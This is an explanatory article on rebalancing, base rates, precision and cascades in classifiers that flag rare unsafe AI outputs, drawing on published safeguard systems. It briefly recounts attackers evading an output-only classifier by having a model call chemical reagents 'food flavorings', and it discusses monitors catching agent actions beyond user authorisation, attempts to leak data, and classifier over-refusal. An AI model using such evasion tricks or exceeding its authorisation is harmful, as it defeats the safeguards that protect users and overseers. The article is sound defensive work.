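# Class rebalancing and subgroup splitting in classifiers of rare unsafe AI outputs

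## Classifiers that flag rare unsafe outputs

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text is to be unsafe. Companies that offer AI systems to the public run these classifiers on users' messages and models' answers to catch requests for help with serious harm and answers that should not be sent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the company's classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when its Fable 5 model receives a request for a restricted biology task or produces a harmful output. When a classifier flags something, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Other systems block the answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer.

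Unsafe items can be very rare, making up one exchange in thousands or even fewer, so people who build classifiers often change the training data. Rebalancing changes the weight or number of unsafe and benign examples so that the model learns to recognise unsafe examples instead of treating nearly everything as benign. Subgroup splitting divides the data or the users into groups with their own labels, models, weights or thresholds, because a rule fitted to the average case can fail on an unusual kind of harm or an unusual group of users.

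### Inputs and types of classifier

The simplest input is a single prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe such classifiers at Google DeepMind, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. A classifier can also take the model's response, or the prompt and response together, and the choice matters because a response can look harmless on its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got past an output-only classifier at Anthropic by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The team then trained a classifier to score the response in the context of the prompt. Hired attackers had found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the old system in 695,000 queries, and found 2 in the new system in 226,000. That is about half the rate, though an estimate based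 on two vulnerabilities is uncertain.

Some risks show only over a whole conversation. In describing how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that the signals can be subtle and spread across messages. Rates per message, per conversation and per user can also differ several-fold on the same traffic, so the meaning of "one in a thousand" depends on which unit is counted.

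Most current safety classifiers are guard models, probes or prompted language models. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to give a safety verdict. Later guard models followed the design of *Llama Guard* (2023), and its later versions are still a common baseline. Llama Guard generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token (a word or a fragment of one). It computes a probability for each candidate token, and this probability can be used to score the text. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which adapts a Llama Guard model to Taiwanese usage, sets the score to *p* if the model generates "unsafe" with probability *p*, and to 1 − *p* if it generates "safe" with probability *p*. A model that generates "safe" with probability 0.97 therefore gives the text a score of 0.03.

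Classifying text by generating a verdict takes a lot of compute. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 0.3 billion parameters that takes the list of possible labels as part of its input and scores them all in one pass. The paper compares it with guard models that have 7 to 27 billion parameters and generate their verdicts token by token.

A probe needs even less computation. It is a small model, often just a logistic regression, that takes as input the activations of the large model being monitored (the internal numbers that model computes as it processes text). The large model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by learned weights, averages the results over the text, adds a constant and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that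 a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose model given the text and an instruction to judge it. It needs no training data specific to the task. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, it answers yes or no instead of giving a score, so the operator cannot slightly adjust its strictness by moving a threshold.

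Companies combine these types. In Anthropic's production system, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a probe runs on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a fine-tuned guard model. The final decision is based on a weighted average of the two models' outputs. This arrangement, called a cascade, allows the first stage to raise many false alarms because each one only leads to some extra computing.

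### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The operator turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and flagging every item that scores at or above it. Each item then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. The counts below are for Llama Guard 3 8B, a 2024 guard model, on a benchmark of 6,361 prompts in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026).

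| | Classifier flags it | Classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe item | true positive: 4,241 | false negative: 1,520 |
| Benign item | false positive: 29 | true negative: 571 |

Three ratios come from these cells:

- Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags: 4,241 of 5,761, or 73.6%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags: 29 of 600, or 4.8%.
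- Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe: 4,241 of 4,270, or 99.3%.

The very high precision is weak evidence of a good classifier because about 91% of the prompts in this benchmark are harmful. With so few benign prompts, even a poor classifier could produce only a few false alarms. Precision depends on the mix of unsafe and benign items because it is calculated from both classes. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single class, so changing the mix doesn't affect them as long as each class contains the same kinds of items.

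Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more unsafe items but also flags more benign ones, so a single pair of error rates describes only one threshold. AUROC and AUPRC summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn unsafe item scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, with ties counting half, so random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Precision depends on the share of unsafe items in the test set, and random scores give an AUPRC of about that share. Chu and colleagues report that their fine-tuning raised AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970 on a test set that was 20% unsafe, where random scores would have given about 0.20.

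Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here, because it mostly reflects how common the larger class is. If one item in 10,000 is unsafe, a program that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.99% and a recall of zero. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. The same problem arises when most items are unsafe. On the benchmark in the table, Llama Guard 3 has an accuracy of 75.6%, while a program that flagged every prompt would reach 90.6%.

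### Base rate and training share

The base rate, π, is the share of unsafe items in the traffic the classifier runs on. It depends on users and models, and the builder has to estimate it. The training share, ρ, is the share of unsafe items in the training data. The builder chooses this share, and it is nearly always much higher than π.

The main reason is that finding unsafe examples takes so much labelling. At a base rate of one in 10,000, collecting 1,000 unsafe examples from randomly sampled traffic would mean labelling about 10 million items. So builders look for unsafe examples where they are likely to be, or make them. Kramár and colleagues used short attack prompts that cybersecurity experts had curated and labelled, and longer attack conversations that were synthetic, but much of their benign data was a random sample of user traffic with personal details removed. Anthropic trains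 its classifiers on synthetic data that it generates from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Unsafe examples appear to be much more common in the TWGuard dataset than in real chatbot use. Chu and colleagues started with 21,012 distinct prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and used two automatic toxicity scorers to pick out 930 suspicious ones, of which human annotators labelled 48 unsafe. They took another 621 unsafe examples from a web forum. They then had a language model without safety training write unsafe variants of safe prompts, and annotators accepted 633 of these. The finished pool was 7.18% unsafe. This is best read as a training share, although the paper calls it the natural distribution of real conversations because an earlier chat dataset has a similar share. The 48 unsafe prompts found in the chatbot log are only 0.23% of the 21,012.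 The true share in the log may be higher, since nobody labelled the prompts that the scorers passed over.

Other builders don't try to match traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) trained one of its guards on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary prompts. The researchers included each harmful request three times to make the two classes equal in size, which sets ρ to 50% regardless of π.

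The share of harmful examples in a test set can differ from the share in real traffic. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, uses one test set that is 43.7% harmful and another that is entirely harmful, but only a few percent of real Polish user traffic is harmful. On that traffic, a small version of Qwen3Guard, a widely used guard model, had a precision of 11.4%. The paper warns that system rankings on test sets enriched with harmful examples do not carry over to real traffic.

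### Published base rates

Companies seldom publish how much of their traffic is unsafe, and the figures that exist depend heavily on the definition and on the instrument.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure for psychosis or mania is 0.07% when counted by weekly active users. These figures measure user distress, which is broader than unsafe model answers. OpenAI measured them on production traffic with its own detection system and written definitions, and it cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the detector wrongly flags one benign message in 10,000, the measured rate will be about double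 the true one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort the user's grasp of reality, for instance because the model confirmed a delusion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for severity on written criteria. It graded 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, as severe. In a comparison with human labels, the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and over 95% of the larger model's grades were within one level of the human grade. Agreement within one level is a loose check on the severe count, since a "moderate" conversation graded "severe" would pass it and still inflate the count.

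Base rates are far lower for the most serious kinds of misuse. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company then ran a prompted Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The model may have missed cases, and paid contractors are not typical users, so this does not show that the base rate is zero. But it suggests that even one in 10,000 is far too high an estimate for some harms.

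Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's production cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic in a month-long trial. This flag rate differs from the base rate of unsafe exchanges because it includes benign exchanges flagged by mistake and leaves out unsafe ones that the cascade missed. Estimating the base rate properly requires a sample with known selection probabilities and a check on the labels. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (Dobi, 2026) describes such a system, in which a model guides the sampling, a language model labels the sample, and the resulting rates have confidence intervals.

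### A running example

The later arithmetic uses a hypothetical service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are unsafe, so the unsafe fraction π is 0.0001. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| One day's traffic | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Benign | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

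The error rates are realistic for a single classifier. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study caught 91.4% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of ordinary benign ones. A full production cascade can produce far fewer false alarms. Anthropic's flags 0.05% of all traffic, so its false-positive rate cannot be much above 0.05% even if every flag is a mistake.

The hypothetical classifier has an accuracy of 99.0%, lower than the 99.99% of a program that never flags anything. But each day it catches 900 unsafe exchanges that the program would miss, while raising 99,990 false alarms.

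## How a low base rate limits what a flag means

The classifier in the running example flags 100,890 exchanges a day, and only 900 of them are unsafe. Its precision is therefore 0.9%, and a reviewer who opens flagged exchanges at random will read about 112 for every unsafe one. Precision is this low because benign exchanges outnumber unsafe ones by 9,999 to 1, so the 1% of benign exchanges that the classifier flags far outnumber the 90% of unsafe exchanges that it catches.

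### Precision and the odds form

Precision depends on the base rate π, the recall and the false-positive rate. A share π of the traffic is unsafe, and the classifier flags a fraction of it equal to its recall, so true flags make up π × recall of all traffic. False flags make up (1 − π) × false-positive rate. Precision is true flags divided by all flags:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

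Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, apply this formula to events such as cardiac arrest in hospital. They point out that precision falls towards zero as the event gets rarer, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

The same relation is easier to use with odds, meaning the ratio of unsafe items to benign ones. Dividing true flags by false flags gives:

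odds after a flag = odds before × recall / false-positive rate

The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the false-positive rate, which in the running example is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. A flag multiplies the odds that an exchange is unsafe by this ratio. The odds are 1 to 9,999 before the flag and 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, after it. The flag is strong evidence, but unsafe exchanges are so rare that a flagged one is still almost certainly benign.

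This table gives the precision of a classifier with 90% recall at several base rates:

| Base rate | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When unsafe items are rare, making them ten times rarer lowers precision about as much as making false positives ten times more common. A classifier that looks excellent on a test set where one item in ten is unsafe can be nearly useless as a basis for action when only one item in 10,000 is unsafe.

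Scores that combine precision and recall have the same problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict from an AI agent's early steps that it will later do something unethical. Its test trajectories come in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, and its main measure is based on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.667 in all five domains, which is what a monitor gets by flagging everything when half the items are unethical. At a base rate of one in 10,000, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.0002.

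### Lowering the false-positive rate

For half of all flags to be right, true flags must equal false flags in number, so the false-positive rate has to be recall × π / (1 − π). In the running example that is 0.009%, or one benign exchange in about 11,000. Reaching 90% precision would require a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Rates this small are hard to measure, because even at 0.009% a test on 10,000 benign exchanges would produce only about one false alarm.

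Raising recall barely improves precision. If the classifier caught every unsafe exchange, it would find another 100 a day, and precision would rise from 0.89% to 0.99%. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 90% can multiply the odds that a flagged exchange is unsafe by at most 1.11. The false-positive rate can fall much further, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% at 90% recall would raise precision to 8.3%. A stricter threshold that achieved the 0.1% rate but reduced recall to 60% would still give a precision of 5.7%. However, it would miss 300 more unsafe exchanges a day, so higher precision alone doesn't make it the better choice.

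Operators therefore need to compare classifiers at the false-positive rate they can tolerate, because the classifier with the highest overall accuracy can miss more unsafe outputs at that rate. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared language models with and without step-by-step reasoning on detecting unsafe text and hallucinations. Reasoning raised accuracy, but the models had better recall without it at strict thresholds, where few benign items get flagged. According to the paper, practical use often requires a false-positive rate below 1%.

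*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argued that, because break-ins to computer systems are rare, the false alarm rate is what limits the performance of software that detects them, under reasonable assumptions. Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. This is surprising because people tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. The argument doesn't depend on what is being detected, so it applies equally to safety classifiers.

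### Low precision in practice

Recent monitoring of AI systems shows the same pattern. The data company Snowflake built a detector for people using AI agents to carry out cyberattacks and tried it on internal data. According to Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21, or 3.4%. Another 561 were authorised engineering or security work, and the remaining 28 were possible detections or needed more context. Much of the authorised work resembled an attack in its mechanics because engineers were checking permissions, troubleshooting systems and reviewing defences.

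*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools. Its evaluators are language models prompted to look for failures such as mishandling a student's safety or stating something false. Over six months, they made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second language model did not corroborate 94% of those failures. The false-positive rate was also unstable. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of answers that passed fell from 97% to 11% in one day, although the answers had not become worse.

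Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. Bulgakov and Turchin give a formula for the savings from acting on predictions, as a share of the cost of doing nothing:

savings = recall × (*e* − *k* / precision)

Acting on a flag is worthwhile only if precision is greater than *k* / *e*, where *k* is the downside of acting on one flag divided by the harm from one event, and *e* is the chance that acting on a true flag prevents that harm. At a precision of 0.9%, even a perfectly effective response must have a downside smaller than about 1/112 of the harm it prevents. Banning users might well fail that test, because most banned users would be innocent. Running a second, more careful classifier has a much smaller downside.

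### Two classifiers in a row

Suppose the service in the running example sends its 100,890 flagged exchanges to a second classifier, which also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and acts only if both classifiers flag an exchange. The second classifier flags 810 of the 900 unsafe exchanges and about 1,000 of the 99,990 benign ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second classifier processes only 1% of the traffic.

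Each flag multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 90, so flags from two classifiers multiply them by 8,100. This holds only if the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label. Athey, Sawmya and Shavit (2025), in *Cascade Detector Analysis and Application to Biomedical Microscopy*, derive the accuracy of cascades under this assumption and name it as the main limitation of their theory. Some samples are harder than others, so detectors tend to fail on the same ones.

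For a safety classifier, the hard benign items might be toxicology homework, crime fiction or a security engineer's questions. Suppose 1% of benign exchanges are like this, and each classifier flags half of them but only about 0.5% of other benign exchanges, so its overall false-positive rate is still 1%. Even if the two classifiers err independently within the hard group, both will flag a quarter of it, or 0.25% of all benign traffic. The cascade then raises about 25,000 false alarms a day instead of 1,000, and precision is 3% instead of 45%.

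If *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) are the two classifiers' chances of wrongly flagging benign item *x*, the cascade's false-positive rate is the average of *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) over benign items. This equals the product of the two overall false-positive rates plus the covariance of *a* and *b*, which is positive when both classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same items. Testing each classifier separately can't measure the covariance, so the operator has to test the whole cascade on benign traffic.

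Correlation has the opposite effect on unsafe items. If the same attacks are easy for both classifiers to detect, the second one discards fewer of the true flags, and recall falls by less than the product of the two recalls implies. However, the cascade cannot catch an unsafe item that the first classifier does not flag, which is another reason to set the first threshold low.

### Measured results from cascades

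Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates before and after the second stage of a cascade. Claude Code is a coding agent, and the classifier decides whether to block its actions, such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere. The first stage is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same prompt, but its final instruction is to reason carefully before deciding.

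| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Full cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's use | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised | Share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the real actions, the likelihood ratio rises from 11 to about 208, although 52 dangerous actions are too few to estimate the second figure precisely. The second stage also flagged about 4.7% of the first stage's false alarms. If the second classifier in the running example flagged the same share, precision would be about 15%, well below the 45% expected if the two classifiers were independent.

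A false alarm causes little disruption here because Anthropic designed the system to give the agent the reason for the block and let it try a safer route. The agent stops and asks a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

MagicSchool's solution also resembles a cascade, except that every stage repeats the same classifier. Rohlfs and colleagues ran some evaluators up to five times on each answer and put a failure in the main review queue only if every run reported it. They also changed the underlying model for some evaluators and rewrote instructions so that borderline cases would pass. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the old system produced 4,002 flags, 24 of them correct, and the new one produced 88, 43 of them correct. Precision therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. Because the team made all three changes together, we can't tell from these totals how much the repeated runs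 contributed.

Repeating a classifier removes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that come from how the model understands the task. One evaluator, which checks whether an answer addresses everything the user asked for, still wrongly flagged 20 of the 2,482 cases after five unanimous runs. If the runs had erred independently, each would have needed a false-positive rate of about 38% to produce that many. More likely, the same cases misled the model every time. The new system did catch all 570 severe failures that the team had written as a check, but those were deliberately unambiguous, so they are weak evidence about its recall on subtle failures.

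A second classifier that works from different information should share fewer mistakes with the first. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this when they built the Constitutional Classifiers++ cascade. They compared a probe, which uses the protected model's activations, with two separate language models fine-tuned as classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with those of the smaller language model than the two language models' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the smaller model also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. But they measured the correlations on attempted attacks, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than about shared false alarms on ordinary traffic.

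The final system decides on a weighted average of the two stages' log-odds scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. A high probe score can therefore lead to a flag even when the classifier's score is slightly too low to flag the output alone. Because the stages don't have to agree, multiplying their error rates no longer gives the system's error rate.

The system would have refused 0.05% of queries in its month-long trial, compared with 0.38% for the original 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers. The new design doesn't explain the whole drop, since Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for their own implementation of the previous generation and 0.036% for an intermediate cascade without a probe. The reduction in computation is clearer. The final system needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation did, compared with 27.8% for the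 intermediate cascade.

A refusal rate also limits precision. Correctly flagged queries make up a share π × recall of all traffic, so precision equals π × recall divided by the share of traffic flagged. If one query in 10,000 were unsafe, flagging 0.05% of queries would give a precision of at most 20%, even with perfect recall. At one in a million, the maximum would be 0.2%. The true base rate for requests about weapons of mass destruction is unknown, but it may well be low enough that most refusals are mistakes, though at 0.05% of traffic those mistakes affect few users.

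### Anthropic's self-assessment

Some monitoring systems flag conversations for later investigation without blocking anything. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After Claude responds to a user, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read the instruction and write a few more tokens. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that users don't see the assessments and that the method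 covers a large portion of Claude's global traffic.

Anthropic compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger prompted classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations the classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. The first figure gives a likelihood ratio of 78. Precision also depends on what share of conversations the stronger classifier would flag, so the table shows results for 10 million conversations at several assumed rates.

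| Share the stronger classifier would flag | Flags that match it | Other flags | Precision against the stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78,000 | 99,000 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | 99,900 | 7.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 780 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 78 | 99,999 | 0.08% |

At a base rate of one in 10,000, a recall of 94% instead of 78% would raise the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe only from 0.77% to 0.93%. The priority score probably matters more to reviewers, since starting with the highest-scoring outputs works like setting a stricter threshold.

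These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the stronger classifier flags one conversation in 1,000, only half of its flags are correct, and self-assessment matches its correct and incorrect flags equally often. If only the correct matching flags count as true positives, self-assessment's precision would be 3.6% instead of 7.2%. Precision could also be higher than measured, because some of the "false positives" may be misuse that the stronger classifier missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so at least some of its additional detections are real. The 78% recall excludes harmful conversations that both classifiers miss, so recall across all harmful conversations could be much lower.

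## Changing the class balance: methods and what they do to scores

A random training sample of the running example's traffic would contain one unsafe exchange for every 9,999 benign ones. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss, a penalty that grows as an example's score moves away from the correct label. Benign examples make up nearly all of that average, so a model can reach a low loss while learning little about the unsafe ones. Rebalancing gives the unsafe examples more influence and also raises the scores. An operator could often get the same flags more easily by lowering the threshold.

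### Class weights, undersampling and oversampling

Class weights multiply each example's loss by a number that depends on its label:

weighted loss = average over all examples of (weight of the example's class × the example's loss)

The classic choice is to weight each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. If one in 10,000 training examples is unsafe, each unsafe example counts 9,999 times as much as a benign one, so the two classes carry equal total weight. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, note that with unlimited data this loss targets balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on unsafe and benign items.

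Random undersampling keeps every unsafe example and a random fraction of the benign ones. Random oversampling repeats the unsafe examples, as in the earlier guard with three copies of each harmful request. On average, weighting unsafe examples by *w*, copying them *w* times and keeping one benign example in *w* all have the same effect on the training share ρ:

new ρ / (1 − new ρ) = *w* × old ρ / (1 − old ρ)

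Neural networks learn from small batches of examples. If one example in 10,000 is unsafe and a batch holds 64, an unsafe example appears in about one batch in 156, and with a weight of 9,999 it far outweighs the rest of the batch. Oversampling spreads the same influence over many batches, but the model sees the same few texts repeatedly and may memorise them. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) reports that duplicated examples lead to overfitting. It describes an alternative, rejection sampling, which draws each example once and keeps it with a probability proportional to the cost of misclassifying it. The builder trains several models on different samples drawn this way and combines them.

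Undersampling saves computing and labelling but discards data, which matters more for some models than for others. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied wars between pairs of countries, where only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were wars. They showed that researchers could collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful cases without making their estimates much less precise. If peaceful cases cost anything to collect, King and Zeng rarely saw a reason to collect more than two to five times as many peaceful cases as wars.

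That advice is less safe for a classifier with a very low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.01%, only one benign exchange in 10,000 causes a false alarm, so a training set with 5,000 random benign exchanges will probably contain none of these most important examples. King and Zeng's result assumes that the logistic regression has the right form everywhere, including where there is hardly any data.

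### SMOTE and focal loss

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, makes new unsafe examples instead of copying old ones. It picks an unsafe example *x*, finds its nearest unsafe neighbours, chooses one of them, *x*′, at random, and places a new point somewhere on the line between the two:

new point = *x* + *u* × (*x*′ − *x*), with *u* drawn at random between 0 and 1

SMOTE works on lists of numbers, so to use it on text, a builder would have to apply it to embeddings or to the activations that a probe reads. The new points it creates may not be unsafe. For example, a point halfway between a request about explosives and a request about poisons might land among ordinary chemistry questions. And because every new point lies between two existing ones, SMOTE can't supply a kind of harm that the training data lacks.

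Focal loss changes the weight of each example according to how well the model already handles it. Computer vision researchers introduced it in 2017 for finding objects in images, where nearly every candidate region is background. If *q* is the score that the model gives to the correct class, then:

focal loss = −(1 − *q*)^γ × log *q*

With γ = 0, focal loss is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. With γ = 2, a common setting, the loss is multiplied by 0.0001 when the model gives the correct class a score of 0.99, and by 0.25 when that score is 0.5. Most easy examples are benign, so the total influence of benign examples falls sharply. Builders often add a class weight as well.

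Focal loss also changes what a score means. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest, on average, when the score equals the true probability. With γ = 2 and no class weight, the average focal loss for an item with a one in 10,000 chance of being unsafe is lowest at a score of about 0.034. Items with a true probability of 0.5 still score 0.5, and the order of items stays the same. Focal loss moves other scores towards 0.5 by an amount that varies from item to item, so adding a constant to the log-odds cannot undo the change.

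### Weights as costs and thresholds

Class weights have a simpler effect. Suppose a certain text has a true probability *p* of being unsafe, and the builder trains with cross-entropy and a weight of *w* on unsafe examples. The average loss at score *s* is

−*w* × *p* × log *s* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *s*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best score:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

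The weight multiplies the odds by *w*, so a weighted model with a threshold of 0.5 flags the same items as an unweighted model with a threshold of 1 / (1 + *w*).

Costs lead to the same rule. Passing an item has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. As Ling and Sheng set out, flagging is the cheaper choice when

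*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

So a weight of *w* amounts to treating a miss as *w* times as costly as a false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general version for resampling. To make a learner that uses the threshold *t*₀ behave as if its threshold were *t*, the builder multiplies the number of benign examples by

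[*t* / (1 − *t*)] × [(1 − *t*₀) / *t*₀]

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold is 0.01. The builder can keep one benign example in 99 and leave the threshold at 0.5, or keep all the data and set the threshold to 0.01. Elkan recommends training on the data as given and choosing the threshold afterwards.

Balancing the classes therefore sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, even if the builder doesn't intend it to. At a base rate of one in 10,000, full balancing treats a miss as 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier then flags every item that is more likely to be unsafe than the average item.

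Logit adjustment makes the same shift without weights or resampling. The logit is the log-odds of a score, or, with several classes, the raw number for each class before the model turns these numbers into probabilities. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) gives the two versions, which it applied to photographs of snakes where the commonest species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5:

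- After training, subtract τ × log(class share) from each class's logit, and pick the class with the highest result.
- During training, add τ × log(class share) to each logit inside the loss, and use the plain logits afterwards.

With τ = 1 and two classes, both versions are meant to produce the scores a model would give if half of all items were unsafe. In a logistic regression with an unconstrained intercept, the second version changes only the intercept, because the intercept can offset any added constant. In a deep network, the second version can also change how training proceeds.

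Balanced scores are the right target only if the two error rates matter equally. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) contrasts the standard form of logit adjustment, which aims for balanced scores, with LADE, which adjusts the logits to the class mix of the test set. A safety classifier needs something like LADE because its traffic is far from balanced.

### Prior correction

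Prior correction converts scores from a rebalanced model into probabilities for real traffic. The text of an item, *x*, multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by a likelihood ratio, just as a flag does:

odds given *x* = odds for a random item × P(*x* | unsafe) / P(*x* | benign)

Suppose the builder's sampling depends only on the class. Unsafe training examples are then a random sample of unsafe traffic, benign ones are a random sample of benign traffic, and the likelihood ratio is the same in training as in deployment. Taking logs:

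logit p(trained) = log[ρ/(1−ρ)] + log likelihood ratio

logit p(deployed) = log[π/(1−π)] + log likelihood ratio

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the likelihood ratio:

**logit p(deployed) = logit p(trained) + log[π/(1−π)] − log[ρ/(1−ρ)]**

The correction shifts every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. With balanced training, ρ = 0.5 and the last term is zero. At π = 0.0001, the middle term is log(1/9,999), or about −9.21. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1. The correction changes these to 99 to 9,999, which is a probability of about 0.0098.

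| Score after balanced training | Probability if one item in 1,000 is unsafe | Probability if one in 10,000 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

At the lower base rate, an item has to score 0.9999 before it is as likely to be unsafe as benign. If the operator's estimate of the base rate π is ten times too high, the corrected odds are also ten times too high, and published base rates are uncertain enough for an error that large.

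For logistic regression, King and Zeng make the correction by subtracting a constant from the intercept and leaving the other coefficients unchanged. They trace the result to Prentice and Pyke (1979) in epidemiology and to Manski and Lerman (1977) in econometrics, who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. Elkan derived the same adjustment for any accurate probability estimate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) gave it for classifiers with any number of classes, along with an iterative method for estimating the new base rate from unlabelled items.

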